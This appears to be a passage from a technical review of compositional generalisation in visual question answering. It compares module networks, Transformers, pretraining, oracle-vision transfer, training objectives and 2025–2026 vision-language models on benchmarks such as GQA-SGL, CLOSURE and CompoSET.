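Yamada and colleagues used GQA's programs to build GQA-SGL, the test of new combinations in questions about photographs. Some descriptions in the questions identify an object by its position, others by a property it shares with another object, and others offer two alternatives joined by "or". The test has 50 questions for each of four types: "verify", "query", "choose" and "logical".

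The tree scored six points higher than the standard Transformer, but only 1.5 points higher than the Transformer with programs, a difference of three questions out of 200. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller gap is weak evidence for modules. Guessing would also get about half of GQA's "verify", "logical" and "choose" questions right, because the first two kinds have yes-or-no answers and the third offers two options. The standard Transformer scored between 50% and 55% on those three kinds.

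The advantage may be smaller partly because GQA's questions are simpler. Its longest program has nine steps, while CLOSURE's has 26. The objects in GQA's photographs are also harder to recognise, and a good layout does not fix errors in the object detector.

### What pretraining changes

For CLEVR's images, the networks above used features from an encoder trained to classify photographs. Yamada and colleagues then replaced it with an object detector pretrained on Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects:

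| | CoGenT B, before | CoGenT B, after | CLOSURE, before | CLOSURE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.9 | 87.5 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Transformer with programs | 81.7 | 88.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| TMN, chain | 80.6 | 86.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| TMN, tree | 80.1 | 86.4 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

Pretraining raised every network's accuracy on new objects by at least six points, but helped much less with new kinds of question. Dividing the picture into regions instead of cells did not cause the improvement. When the regions' features came from the original encoder, the standard Transformer scored 77.4% on Condition B, slightly less than with cells.

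Pretraining the whole network on images and text also helps. On GQA-SGL, LXMERT scored 58.0% and MDETR 59.0%, compared with 53.7% for the tree. Both also did better than the tree on ordinary GQA questions, and MDETR's score dropped more between the two tests than the tree's did. Their higher scores on GQA-SGL therefore do not necessarily mean that they combine familiar parts better.

Jensen and Plank found that pretraining did not remove a weakness on yes-or-no questions joined by "and", "or" and "not". They trained BAN from scratch on VQAv2, fine-tuned a pretrained LXMERT on the same data, and tested both on such questions. LXMERT scored 71.96% on VQAv2 and BAN 66.27%. On one set of joined questions, the two were nearly equal with a single logical word, but with several, LXMERT scored 41.68% and BAN 46.30%, both below chance. LXMERT answered "no" too often, and the test includes awkward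 wording such as "Are not trees visible?", so bias and odd phrasing may explain much of the failure. LXMERT handled ordinary questions that people had reworded better than BAN did.

### Training on perfect vision

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation. They argue that uncertainty in the visual input is the main reason VQA models rely on shortcuts instead of learning to reason. If the detector misses the fork in a photograph, a network can answer a question about the fork only by guessing from the other clues, and training rewards it for correct guesses.

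To test this, they trained a small version of LXMERT on GQA with perfect visual input. Instead of the detector's output, this "oracle" received the correct list of objects in each photograph, including those irrelevant to the question. It answered 91.5% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the same design with detected objects. The oracle's accuracy also fell much less on questions whose correct answer was rare for that type of question.

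Object detection can explain little of the difference between rare and common answers. To check whether rare answers involve objects that are harder to detect, Kervadec and colleagues measured how often the detector found the objects needed for each question. At a standard threshold for overlap with the true location, it found 75.8% of those needed for rare answers and 77.1% of those needed for common ones.

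The oracle also developed something like specialised modules. Many of its attention heads behaved differently depending on the operation the question required, such as choosing a colour. When the researchers disabled heads at random, performance on some operations dropped much sooner than on others. The model with detected objects showed neither pattern clearly. Perfect vision may therefore help a Transformer develop specialised parts without being designed to, although similar attention patterns do not prove that it carries out the operations correctly.

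The oracle depended most on attention between word tokens. Replacing this attention with a plain average cut accuracy to 37.9%, and doing the same to the attention from words to image regions cut it to 52.8%. Accuracy was still 91.4% when a plain average replaced the attention between image regions. So the oracle needed to select image information for the words, but it hardly needed attention between image regions.

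An oracle is no use on a new photograph, because nobody supplies the list of objects. Kervadec and colleagues therefore copied its weights into a second network and continued training with detected objects. They reinitialised the first visual layers, since the new inputs were in a different form. These are the accuracies on GQA's test questions, in per cent:

| | Rare answers | Common answers | All GQA |
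|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.9 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Starting from the oracle | 48.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Image-text pretraining | 47.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Oracle, then image-text pretraining | 48.3 | 55.2 | 57.8 |

Starting from the oracle raised accuracy by 5.6 points on rare answers and 6.0 on common ones, so the gap between them did not shrink. This result is at least as consistent with a network that is better overall as with one that relies less on shortcuts. Image-text pretraining gave almost the same benefit. The paper states that such pretraining alone does not improve accuracy on rare answers, but its figures show a rise of 4.6 points. Once the network had this pretraining, starting from the oracle added less than a point on rare answers.

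In a follow-up, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) wrote that the network loses much of the oracle's reasoning during the transfer. They trained the Transformer to predict the question's program as well as the answer. This encourages the Transformer to keep track of the reasoning steps, but the program does not determine the network's layout as it would in a module network. They report that the added task improved accuracy on both ordinary and rare answers.

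However, uncertain vision cannot explain every failure to generalise. Herzig and Berant's BERT network did badly on CLOSURE even with exact descriptions of the scenes, and perfect vision is not always enough for new objects either. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on scenes built from 192 kinds of object, each a combination of shape, size and material. They held back a fifth of the kinds for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of them. A Transformer that received every object's true properties scored almost 100% on the new kinds after training on the most varied set, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the least varied. On familiar kinds, it always scored close to 100%.

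Kapl and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting real images to the Transformer. One used 256 tokens for small patches, and the other compressed these into seven tokens, each meant to describe one object or the background. With a two-layer Transformer, the object tokens raised accuracy on new kinds from 58.8% to 71.1% after training on the 40% set. With five layers, the improvement was only three points, and after training on the 80% set the patches did better. Separating the objects therefore helps most when the data or the network is limited.

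### Training for new combinations

*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) keeps the Transformer's layout and changes what it learns from. The method, DEAL, needs only questions, images and answers, with no programs. Its network resembles LXMERT. It represents each word by one vector and each detected object by five, which are meant to capture separate concepts such as colour and shape.

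The first addition to training tries to keep these concepts apart. Take the vector for a cylinder's colour. DEAL keeps it, replaces all the other vectors with ones from other examples, decodes the result and encodes it again. Training penalises any change in the colour vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat z^{\,i} - z^i \rVert^2$$

If the encoder had mixed the cylinder's shape into its colour, changing the shape would alter this vector and increase the penalty.

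The second addition mixes two training examples. DEAL replaces some of the vectors in one with vectors from the other, then requires the network's output to move by a matching amount:

$$\bar o \approx (1-\delta)\,o + \delta\,\tilde o$$

Here $o$ and $\tilde o$ are the outputs for the two original examples, and $\bar o$ is the output for the mixture. The number $\delta$ measures how much of the difference between the examples the replacement covers, with more weight on vectors that strongly affect the answer. The paper prints the two weights the other way round, probably by mistake, since replacing everything would then leave the output unchanged.

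This gives the network practice with new combinations, but it does not teach the right answers to them. Suppose the first example asks for the colour of a red cylinder, and the second asks whether there is a cube in a scene that contains a yellow one. If DEAL moves the yellow into the first example, the correct answer changes from "red" to "yellow", but the training target lies between the outputs for "red" and "yes". The rule makes the output change gradually with the input, which may discourage the network from depending on a single familiar combination, but it does not represent the steps of a question.

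The paper tests each addition separately on the same network:

| | CoGenT A | CoGenT B | GQA | GQA-SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98.2 | 84.3 | 67.7 | 54.6 |
| With separated concepts | 98.3 | 85.2 | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| With matching changes | 98.8 | 87.1 | 68.1 | 59.1 |
| With both | 99.2 | 88.2 | 69.0 | 61.4 |

Together the additions raised accuracy by 3.9 points on CoGenT's new objects and 6.8 points on GQA-SGL, with much smaller gains on familiar combinations. Because the architecture stays the same, this is good evidence that the training objective matters.

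DEAL's lead over earlier systems is less secure. It scored 1.5 points higher than LXMERT on Condition B and 2.4 points higher than MDETR on GQA-SGL, a difference of about five questions. The paper describes DEAL as working without extra help, but DEAL uses pretrained word vectors from BERT and a pretrained object detector. Yamada and colleagues' standard Transformer, using pretrained detector features, scored 87.5% on Condition B, less than a point below DEAL. The DEAL paper does not include that result in its comparison.

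Large gaps also remain. The paper reports gaps of 10.9 points on CoGenT and 6.8 on GQA, although the GQA gap calculated from its accuracies is 7.6 points.

More varied training data can have a similar effect to a new objective, but how much it helps may depend on the architecture. In *D3*, Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) trained networks on comparison questions that described objects by only some of their attributes, then tested them on questions that used other attributes. Replacing 30% of the training questions with simple ones such as "Is there a shiny object?" raised the accuracy of Vector-NMN, when given correct programs, from 66.3% to 83.3%, but raised MAC's only from 53.3% to 56.6%. Both improved by more than 20 percentage points on counting and existence questions with new combinations of attributes.

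DEAL has not removed the need for a suitable module layout on multi-step questions. The paper does not test DEAL on CLOSURE, and its examples of DEAL's failures include counting and multi-step questions. DEAL's designers attribute the multi-step failures to a Transformer that cannot adapt its processing to the question. They accept that modular methods have the advantage on such questions, and suggest training a module network with DEAL's objective.

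## Pretrained vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the networks described so far learned from a single VQA dataset and had architectures designed for question answering. Current vision-language models learn from vast collections of images and text, and question answering is only one of their uses. They have no reasoning module and no layout set by a program. If the older networks failed because their training data lacked variety, these models should not fail in the same way. By late 2026 the strongest models match people on some tests of spatial reasoning. Others still confuse which colour belongs to which object, especially if they compress a whole caption into one vector.

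### How current models join image and text

Vision-language models are usually built in one of two ways. The more common is to connect a separately trained vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors together with the words. The other is to train a single network on images and text from the start. This design replaces the vision encoder with a linear map that turns each patch of raw pixels into a token.

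Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call the first design late fusion and the second early fusion. Malinowski and Doersch (2018) used "early fusion" for a network that added the question after the image encoder but before pooling. Both designs are early fusion in that sense, because even a model with a connected vision encoder combines the words with every image patch before any pooling.

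Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active parameters, and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. To keep the comparison fair, they trained both designs from scratch, so neither began with a ready-made encoder or language model. For the same amount of computation $C$, the two designs reached nearly the same loss, and in both it fell roughly as

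$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, while late fusion needed more parameters to make the best use of a given amount of computation.

The held-out data came from the same sources as the training data, so this comparison measures average performance. Two designs with equal loss could still differ on new combinations, just as MAC and FiLM had similar CLEVR scores but different error rates on SQOOP.

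In the same study, Shukor and colleagues tested modularity by giving some early-fusion models a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. When the routing rule was learned, the experts came to specialise in images or text, most clearly in the first and last layers. This division of work helped, and the models did better than ones with a fixed rule that sent image and text tokens to separate experts.

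### One vector for the picture and one for the caption

CLIP and similar models combine image and text much later. These dual encoders turn the whole picture into one vector and the whole caption into another, then measure how closely the two align. They can't answer questions, but they are useful for searching large collections because the image vectors can be computed once and stored.

Do such vectors record which property belongs to which object? To find out, Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, made 80 natural-looking synthetic scenes and 1,776 edited versions, each with one change. An edit alters about 8% of the pixels on average, whereas the paired pictures in several older tests differ almost everywhere. A model receives the original picture, the edited one and a caption for each. If $s_{ij}$ is its score for caption $i$ with picture $j$, it passes when

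$$\min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21})$$

so both correct pairs must outscore both incorrect ones. Four random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7%. The best of 22 dual encoders, SigLIP-2 SO400M, passed 13.9% of the time, although it scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older test with the same format.

Two kinds of edit show that the encoders are worse at matching colours to objects than at detecting which colours are present. Suppose a picture contains a red tin and a blue bottle. A "modify" edit changes the tin's colour, so a model can pass by noticing which colours are present. A "swap" edit exchanges the two colours, so both captions contain the same words and only the pairing differs. The encoders scored between 17% and 52% on colour modifications, but 21 of the 22 scored below 6% on colour swaps.

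Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing, because these scores are far below chance. That doesn't follow. Take an encoder that cannot tell the pairings apart but slightly favours one caption:

| | Picture of red tin, blue bottle | Picture of blue tin, red bottle |
|---|---|---|
| "a red tin and a blue bottle" | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| "a blue tin and a red bottle" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

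An encoder that chooses the same caption for both pictures would score zero on every swap without ever preferring the wrong pairing. Delisle and Perona found this pattern on another test, where one version of CLIP chose the right caption for 92% of the "on" pictures but only 22% of the "under" pictures. The difference between modifications and swaps is therefore better evidence than the comparison with chance, and it points to a failure of binding.

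One encoder, DreamLIP, did better on swaps, scoring 18.6% on colour swaps compared with 3.5% for the much larger SigLIP-2 SO400M. Its training used captions rewritten in detail and matched several short parts of each caption to the image. But even DreamLIP scored almost zero on edits to spatial relations.

In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli and Matteucci (2026) also found failures on colour binding and spatial relations across 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. Adding a realistic setting to a plain scene helped the models with spatial relations but made it harder for them to match colours to objects. Repeated objects or colours confused the models, as did swapped attributes.

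Part of the information disappears when the encoder summarises the caption. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed a single relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether a simple classifier could read the new relation from the encoder's output. They trained the classifier on unedited captions only. Its score is its accuracy on the edited captions minus the accuracy expected from guessing:

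| What the classifier receives | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vector for the whole caption | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| A count of each word in the caption | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CLIP's output at the edited word | 0.92 | 0.93 |

For spatial relations, CLIP's summary was much less useful than a list of word counts. The high scores in the last row show that the relation survives until CLIP forms the summary, though they are not surprising, since the output at a word can easily preserve that word's identity. Some of the loss came from fitting captions of up to five sentences into one summary. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, CLIP's summary preserved about half as much of the relation as the word counts did, up from a fifth.

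Their tests cover only the caption side, and their main model is an early version of CLIP. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the matching step. Comparing regions of the picture with segments of the caption, rather than a single vector for each, greatly improved composition. This is close to what Saqur and Narasimhan proposed for VQA, but their idea seems to suit this problem better, because a dual encoder has to decide whether a picture and a caption match, and that depends directly on the links between words and objects.

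Models that process the picture and words together can do better. On 200 of the CompoSET instances, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%. The dual encoders' chance level does not apply here because these models had to make four separate choices between two options, and a model guessing independently each time would pass about 6% of instances. Delisle and Perona tested no newer frontier models.

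### Recognising the parts and combining them

A model that fails on a long caption may not have recognised the parts in the first place. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, separated these possibilities with photographs from Visual Genome. They split each caption into short statements about one object, attribute or relation. The model then had to prefer "There is a sofa in the image" to "There is a chair in the image", and to prefer the full caption to the same caption with "chair" in place of "sofa". Recognition is the accuracy on the short statements, and the integration gap is the share of it that is lost in the full caption:

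$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on full captions}}{\text{accuracy on short statements}}$$

They tested 15 models, including these, where guessing would give a recognition score of 50%:

| | Recognition (%) | Integration gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 69.5 | 2.3 |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6 | 3.7 |
| CLIC | 70.8 | −0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 86.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.2 |

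CE-CLIP and CLIC are versions of CLIP with extra training on composition. Of these versions, CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe, an established test, yet its integration gap was wider than CLIP's. The figures imply that the gap widened because recognition improved more than accuracy on full captions, which rose from about 68% to 70%.

All the gaps are small compared with the recognition errors, so most mistakes on this test come from failing to recognise a part. But the test doesn't require binding, because Gandhi and colleagues excluded any replacement already present in their description of the scene. A model can usually reject the wrong caption by detecting that it mentions something absent from the scene. These edits resemble CompoSET's modifications, not its swaps, so a model could bind poorly and still show a small integration gap.

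The study also tested longer captions, this time with four wrong captions for each correct one. Accuracy on attributes fell as the number of attributes grew, while adding objects or relations made little difference. Accuracy on objects fell mainly with the number of objects. Gandhi and colleagues call this pattern self-load. In models that generate text, such as Qwen3-VL, extra objects reduced accuracy less than in dual encoders, but extra attributes still reduced it markedly.

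The design of the test may explain part of this. If a caption has one attribute, all four wrong captions change it, so recognising that attribute is enough to reject them all. If the caption has four attributes, each wrong caption may change a different one, and the model has to recognise all four. A model that recognises each attribute 90% of the time, independently, would be right only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time, even if long captions were no harder for it to process.

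Another measurement, by Gandhi and colleagues, avoids this problem. They found that in the text encoders of contrastive models, adding attributes brought the vectors for captions with right and wrong attributes closer together than adding objects did. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the text encoder is partly to blame, which fits Garg and Shani's results. The measurement does not show where the problem lies in models that generate answers.

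Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found almost the opposite pattern, with perfect recognition and poor combination. Their pictures show cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible items. The model has to choose a set that meets several requirements at once, such as staying within a budget and containing only compatible items. With eight cards, the two largest models read every card correctly when shown one at a time, but rarely chose a valid set:

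| | Single cards read correctly (%) | Valid set, from picture (%) | Valid set, from text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 18.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 19.8 | 33.5 |

The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B could read every card in the full picture in 362 of 400 cases, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those, so showing all the cards together doesn't explain the failure. The models don't simply have trouble finding the right cards either, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the target items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them, compared with 12.3% when it had to work out the set itself.

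Replacing the picture with text helped, but about two-thirds of the answers from the two largest models were still wrong. Much of the failure must therefore lie in the language model, or in how it learned to use the facts available to it. Dai and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could extract information about the correct items from the models' internal states, so the presence of that information was not enough to produce a valid answer.

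Choosing three cards from eight takes a different skill from binding, because it means searching 56 possible sets for one that meets the requirements. When each group of requirements was tested alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met those for colour and type 95% of the time, budgets 50% and compatibility 30%. Multiplying these rates gives 14%, close to the 13% it achieved with all the requirements together. The calculation is rough, because dropping requirements makes more sets valid, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from weak arithmetic and checking, and that combining the requirements adds little difficulty.

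The effect of the input format also varies. In a second task, the models had to find the cheapest route through a network of 16 connections. Gemma-3-12B succeeded 41% of the time with a picture and 71% with text, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded 39% of the time with a picture and 28% with text. All eight models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters and belong to older families, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

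### Two skills trained apart and tested together

CoGenT and CLOSURE could measure systematic generalisation because their designers knew what the training data left out. Pretraining on web data removes that control, but researchers can restore some of it in later training. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separately taught Qwen2.5-VL to calculate the areas of shapes from their labelled dimensions and to find the shape nearest to a target on a grid. They then tested whether it could combine the two skills by asking for the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour.

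Li and colleagues used 4,000 training examples per skill and made matching versions with pictures and with written descriptions. They compared two kinds of training. Supervised training has the model imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning lets it write its own and rewards a correct final answer in the required format. These are the accuracies on the combined task, in per cent:

| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
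|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Supervised | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

Supervised training made the models almost perfect at each of the two skills but nearly destroyed an ability they already had in text. It apparently taught them two fixed procedures and made them worse at anything else. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect with the same network and the same skills, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

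Reinforcement learning worked much less well with pictures. After training, the 7B model solved 74.6% of the area problems and 83.2% of the grid problems. If the combined task needed one independent success of each kind, the model should have solved about 62% of the combined problems, twice its actual score.

The text results show that the language model can combine the skills, so Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to how visual content is turned into something the model can reason about. Part of the drop may simply come from unfamiliar picture sizes, since the pictures were 512 by 512 pixels in the separate tasks but up to 1,000 by 1,000 in the combined task.

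To strengthen the connection, Li and colleagues had the model describe the picture in words before reasoning, and gave partial rewards for correct intermediate results. Together, these changes raised the scores with pictures to 28.6% for the 3B model and 52.8% for the 7B model. For the 7B model, the description alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 28.0%, while the partial rewards alone raised it to 39.6%. Describing the picture evidently helps only when training also rewards correct intermediate results.

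The improved 7B model also scored 52.8% on a variant of the combined task that asked for the farthest shape instead of the nearest and the larger of two areas instead of their sum, so it had learned more than a single fixed pair of procedures. Both models are small and date from early 2025.

### Specialised heads in a generic network

Neural module networks have separate parts for separate steps by design. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such parts in networks designed without them. They studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and four skills: counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances.

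To test a head's role in counting, the researchers ran the model on a picture of people and on an edited version with a different number of people. They then copied the head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer moved towards the number in the edited picture, the head contributed to counting. They repeated this with different answer formats and picture styles to rule out heads that merely help to print a letter or a digit. They assigned a head to a skill only if it mattered clearly more to that skill than to the others.

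Interfering with the chosen heads harmed the intended skill more than any other skill. The difference, averaged over the skills and after subtracting the effect of random heads, was 28 points in Qwen2.5-VL, 33 in Qwen3-VL and 20 in Gemma-4. It was largest for counting in two of the three models. For position it was only 9 points in Qwen3-VL and 10 in Gemma-4, so position seems to depend on parts that these models use for several skills.

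The question "How many apples are on the left of the box?" requires both counting and judging position. If separate sets of heads serve the two skills, disabling both sets should do more damage than disabling one set and an equal number of random heads. Disabling both sets did do more damage on average, but only by 3 to 8 points. On questions that combined distance and size, disabling the heads for the two irrelevant skills was at least as harmful as disabling the relevant ones in all three models.

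Some specialisation therefore develops without a designed layout, as it did in the Transformer that Kervadec and colleagues trained with perfect vision. Li and Li looked for where the skills are located and did not study where they fail. They also did not withhold the skill combinations in their two-skill questions from training, so it remains unknown whether these heads can work together in new ways, which is what modules were mainly built to do.

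### Programs and sub-questions

Explicit reasoning steps returned in 2023, when ViperGPT and Visual Programming used a general language model to translate a question into a short program that called ready-made vision tools, such as an object detector. This approach resembles NS-VQA but doesn't require training a program generator on one dataset's programs. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, credits such systems with strong results on compositional questions but points out that they depend on their tool libraries, so they struggle when a question needs a tool the library lacks. Johnson and colleagues' modules had the same problem.

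Another objection is that the language model plans the steps without access to the image. This does not matter in CLEVR, where the right program depends only on the question, but for a photograph it may also depend on the scene. For example, the steps useful for judging whether it is safe to cross a street depend on whether there are traffic lights, a zebra crossing or neither. A program can contain branches for such cases, but the planner has to include them in advance.

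Amjith's method keeps the image available throughout. It trains one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write sub-questions, answer each from the image and then give a final answer. The model is given no examples of good sub-questions during training. The reward is 1 if the response contains at least one sub-question with an answer and the final answer is correct, and −1 otherwise. For comparison, Amjith trained the same model with reinforcement learning to answer directly.

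On 500 questions from A-OKVQA, which pairs photographs with questions that need outside knowledge, the original model scored 46.8%. Training to answer directly raised this to 51.6%, and training with sub-questions raised it to 52.2%. The 0.6-point difference is only three questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from the sub-questions.

The difference was larger when Amjith trained on CLEVR's shapes and tested on the photographs. The model with sub-questions scored 49.4% and the direct one 47.0%. Amjith concludes that breaking up a question is a skill that transfers between kinds of image. But the difference is only twelve questions, and Amjith reports no score for the original model with the sub-question prompt, so the prompt itself could be responsible.

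Sub-questions can also lower accuracy. After training on A-OKVQA, the model answered 97.6% of CLEVR questions correctly when it could answer directly, but 81.0% when it had to pose sub-questions first. Many of the sub-questions only reworded the original question, and each one gave the model another chance to make a mistake. Amjith's reward did not depend on whether the intermediate answers were correct. Li and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate results, and that alone added eight points on their two-skill task, which suggests that a similar reward might have helped Amjith's model.

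### Can data do the work of architecture?

Before any of Amjith's training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 97.4% on 500 CLEVR questions. FiLM reached about the same score after training on 700,000 CLEVR questions, and Qwen has no part designed for CLEVR. This supports the view that a broad enough training set now supplies what researchers once had to build into the model. But the score may overstate Qwen's ability, because CLEVR has been public since 2016 and may be in the pretraining data, and because Amjith's scoring accepted any response that contained the correct answer.

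Larger models provide stronger support. In September 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks. These are their scores on four abilities that the older reasoning modules were meant to provide:

| | 2D spatial reasoning | 3D and multiview reasoning | Counting | Visual logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
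| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 89.1 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.0 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 60.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 57.6 |
| Fable 5 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 69.6 | 61.3 |

GPT-6 Astra matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning and led the next-best system by 12 points on three-dimensional reasoning and 14 on visual logic. So general-purpose systems can do more than the failures of 3-billion-parameter models suggest. Counting remains weaker, and even the best system scored 11 points below people.

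The older experiments suggest why broad data might have this effect. More varied combinations in training helped generic networks such as MAC without any change to their design. Web data contains far more combinations than any VQA dataset, so it may supply the variety that generic networks need more than networks with a tree layout do.

Size alone has helped dual encoders less. On CompoSET, scores rose from 4.4% for an early CLIP model to 13.9% for SigLIP-2 SO400M, but hardly improved on swapped colours. DreamLIP, trained on less data but with more detailed captions, did much better on these. Captions that mention a tin but not its colour don't train an encoder to record the colour, however many there are. The argument from scale is therefore more convincing for models in which words and image patches interact throughout the network, and for data that describe which property belongs to which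 object.

None of the frontier scores measures systematic generalisation in the strict sense. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen the cyan cubes that CoGenT withholds, and outsiders cannot check which rarer combinations it has missed. Scores on CoGenT or CLOSURE are hard to find for the newest models, and high scores would be hard to interpret for the same reason. This may not matter much to someone who only wants correct answers about ordinary photographs, but it matters for predicting how a model will handle a scene unlike anything in its training data.
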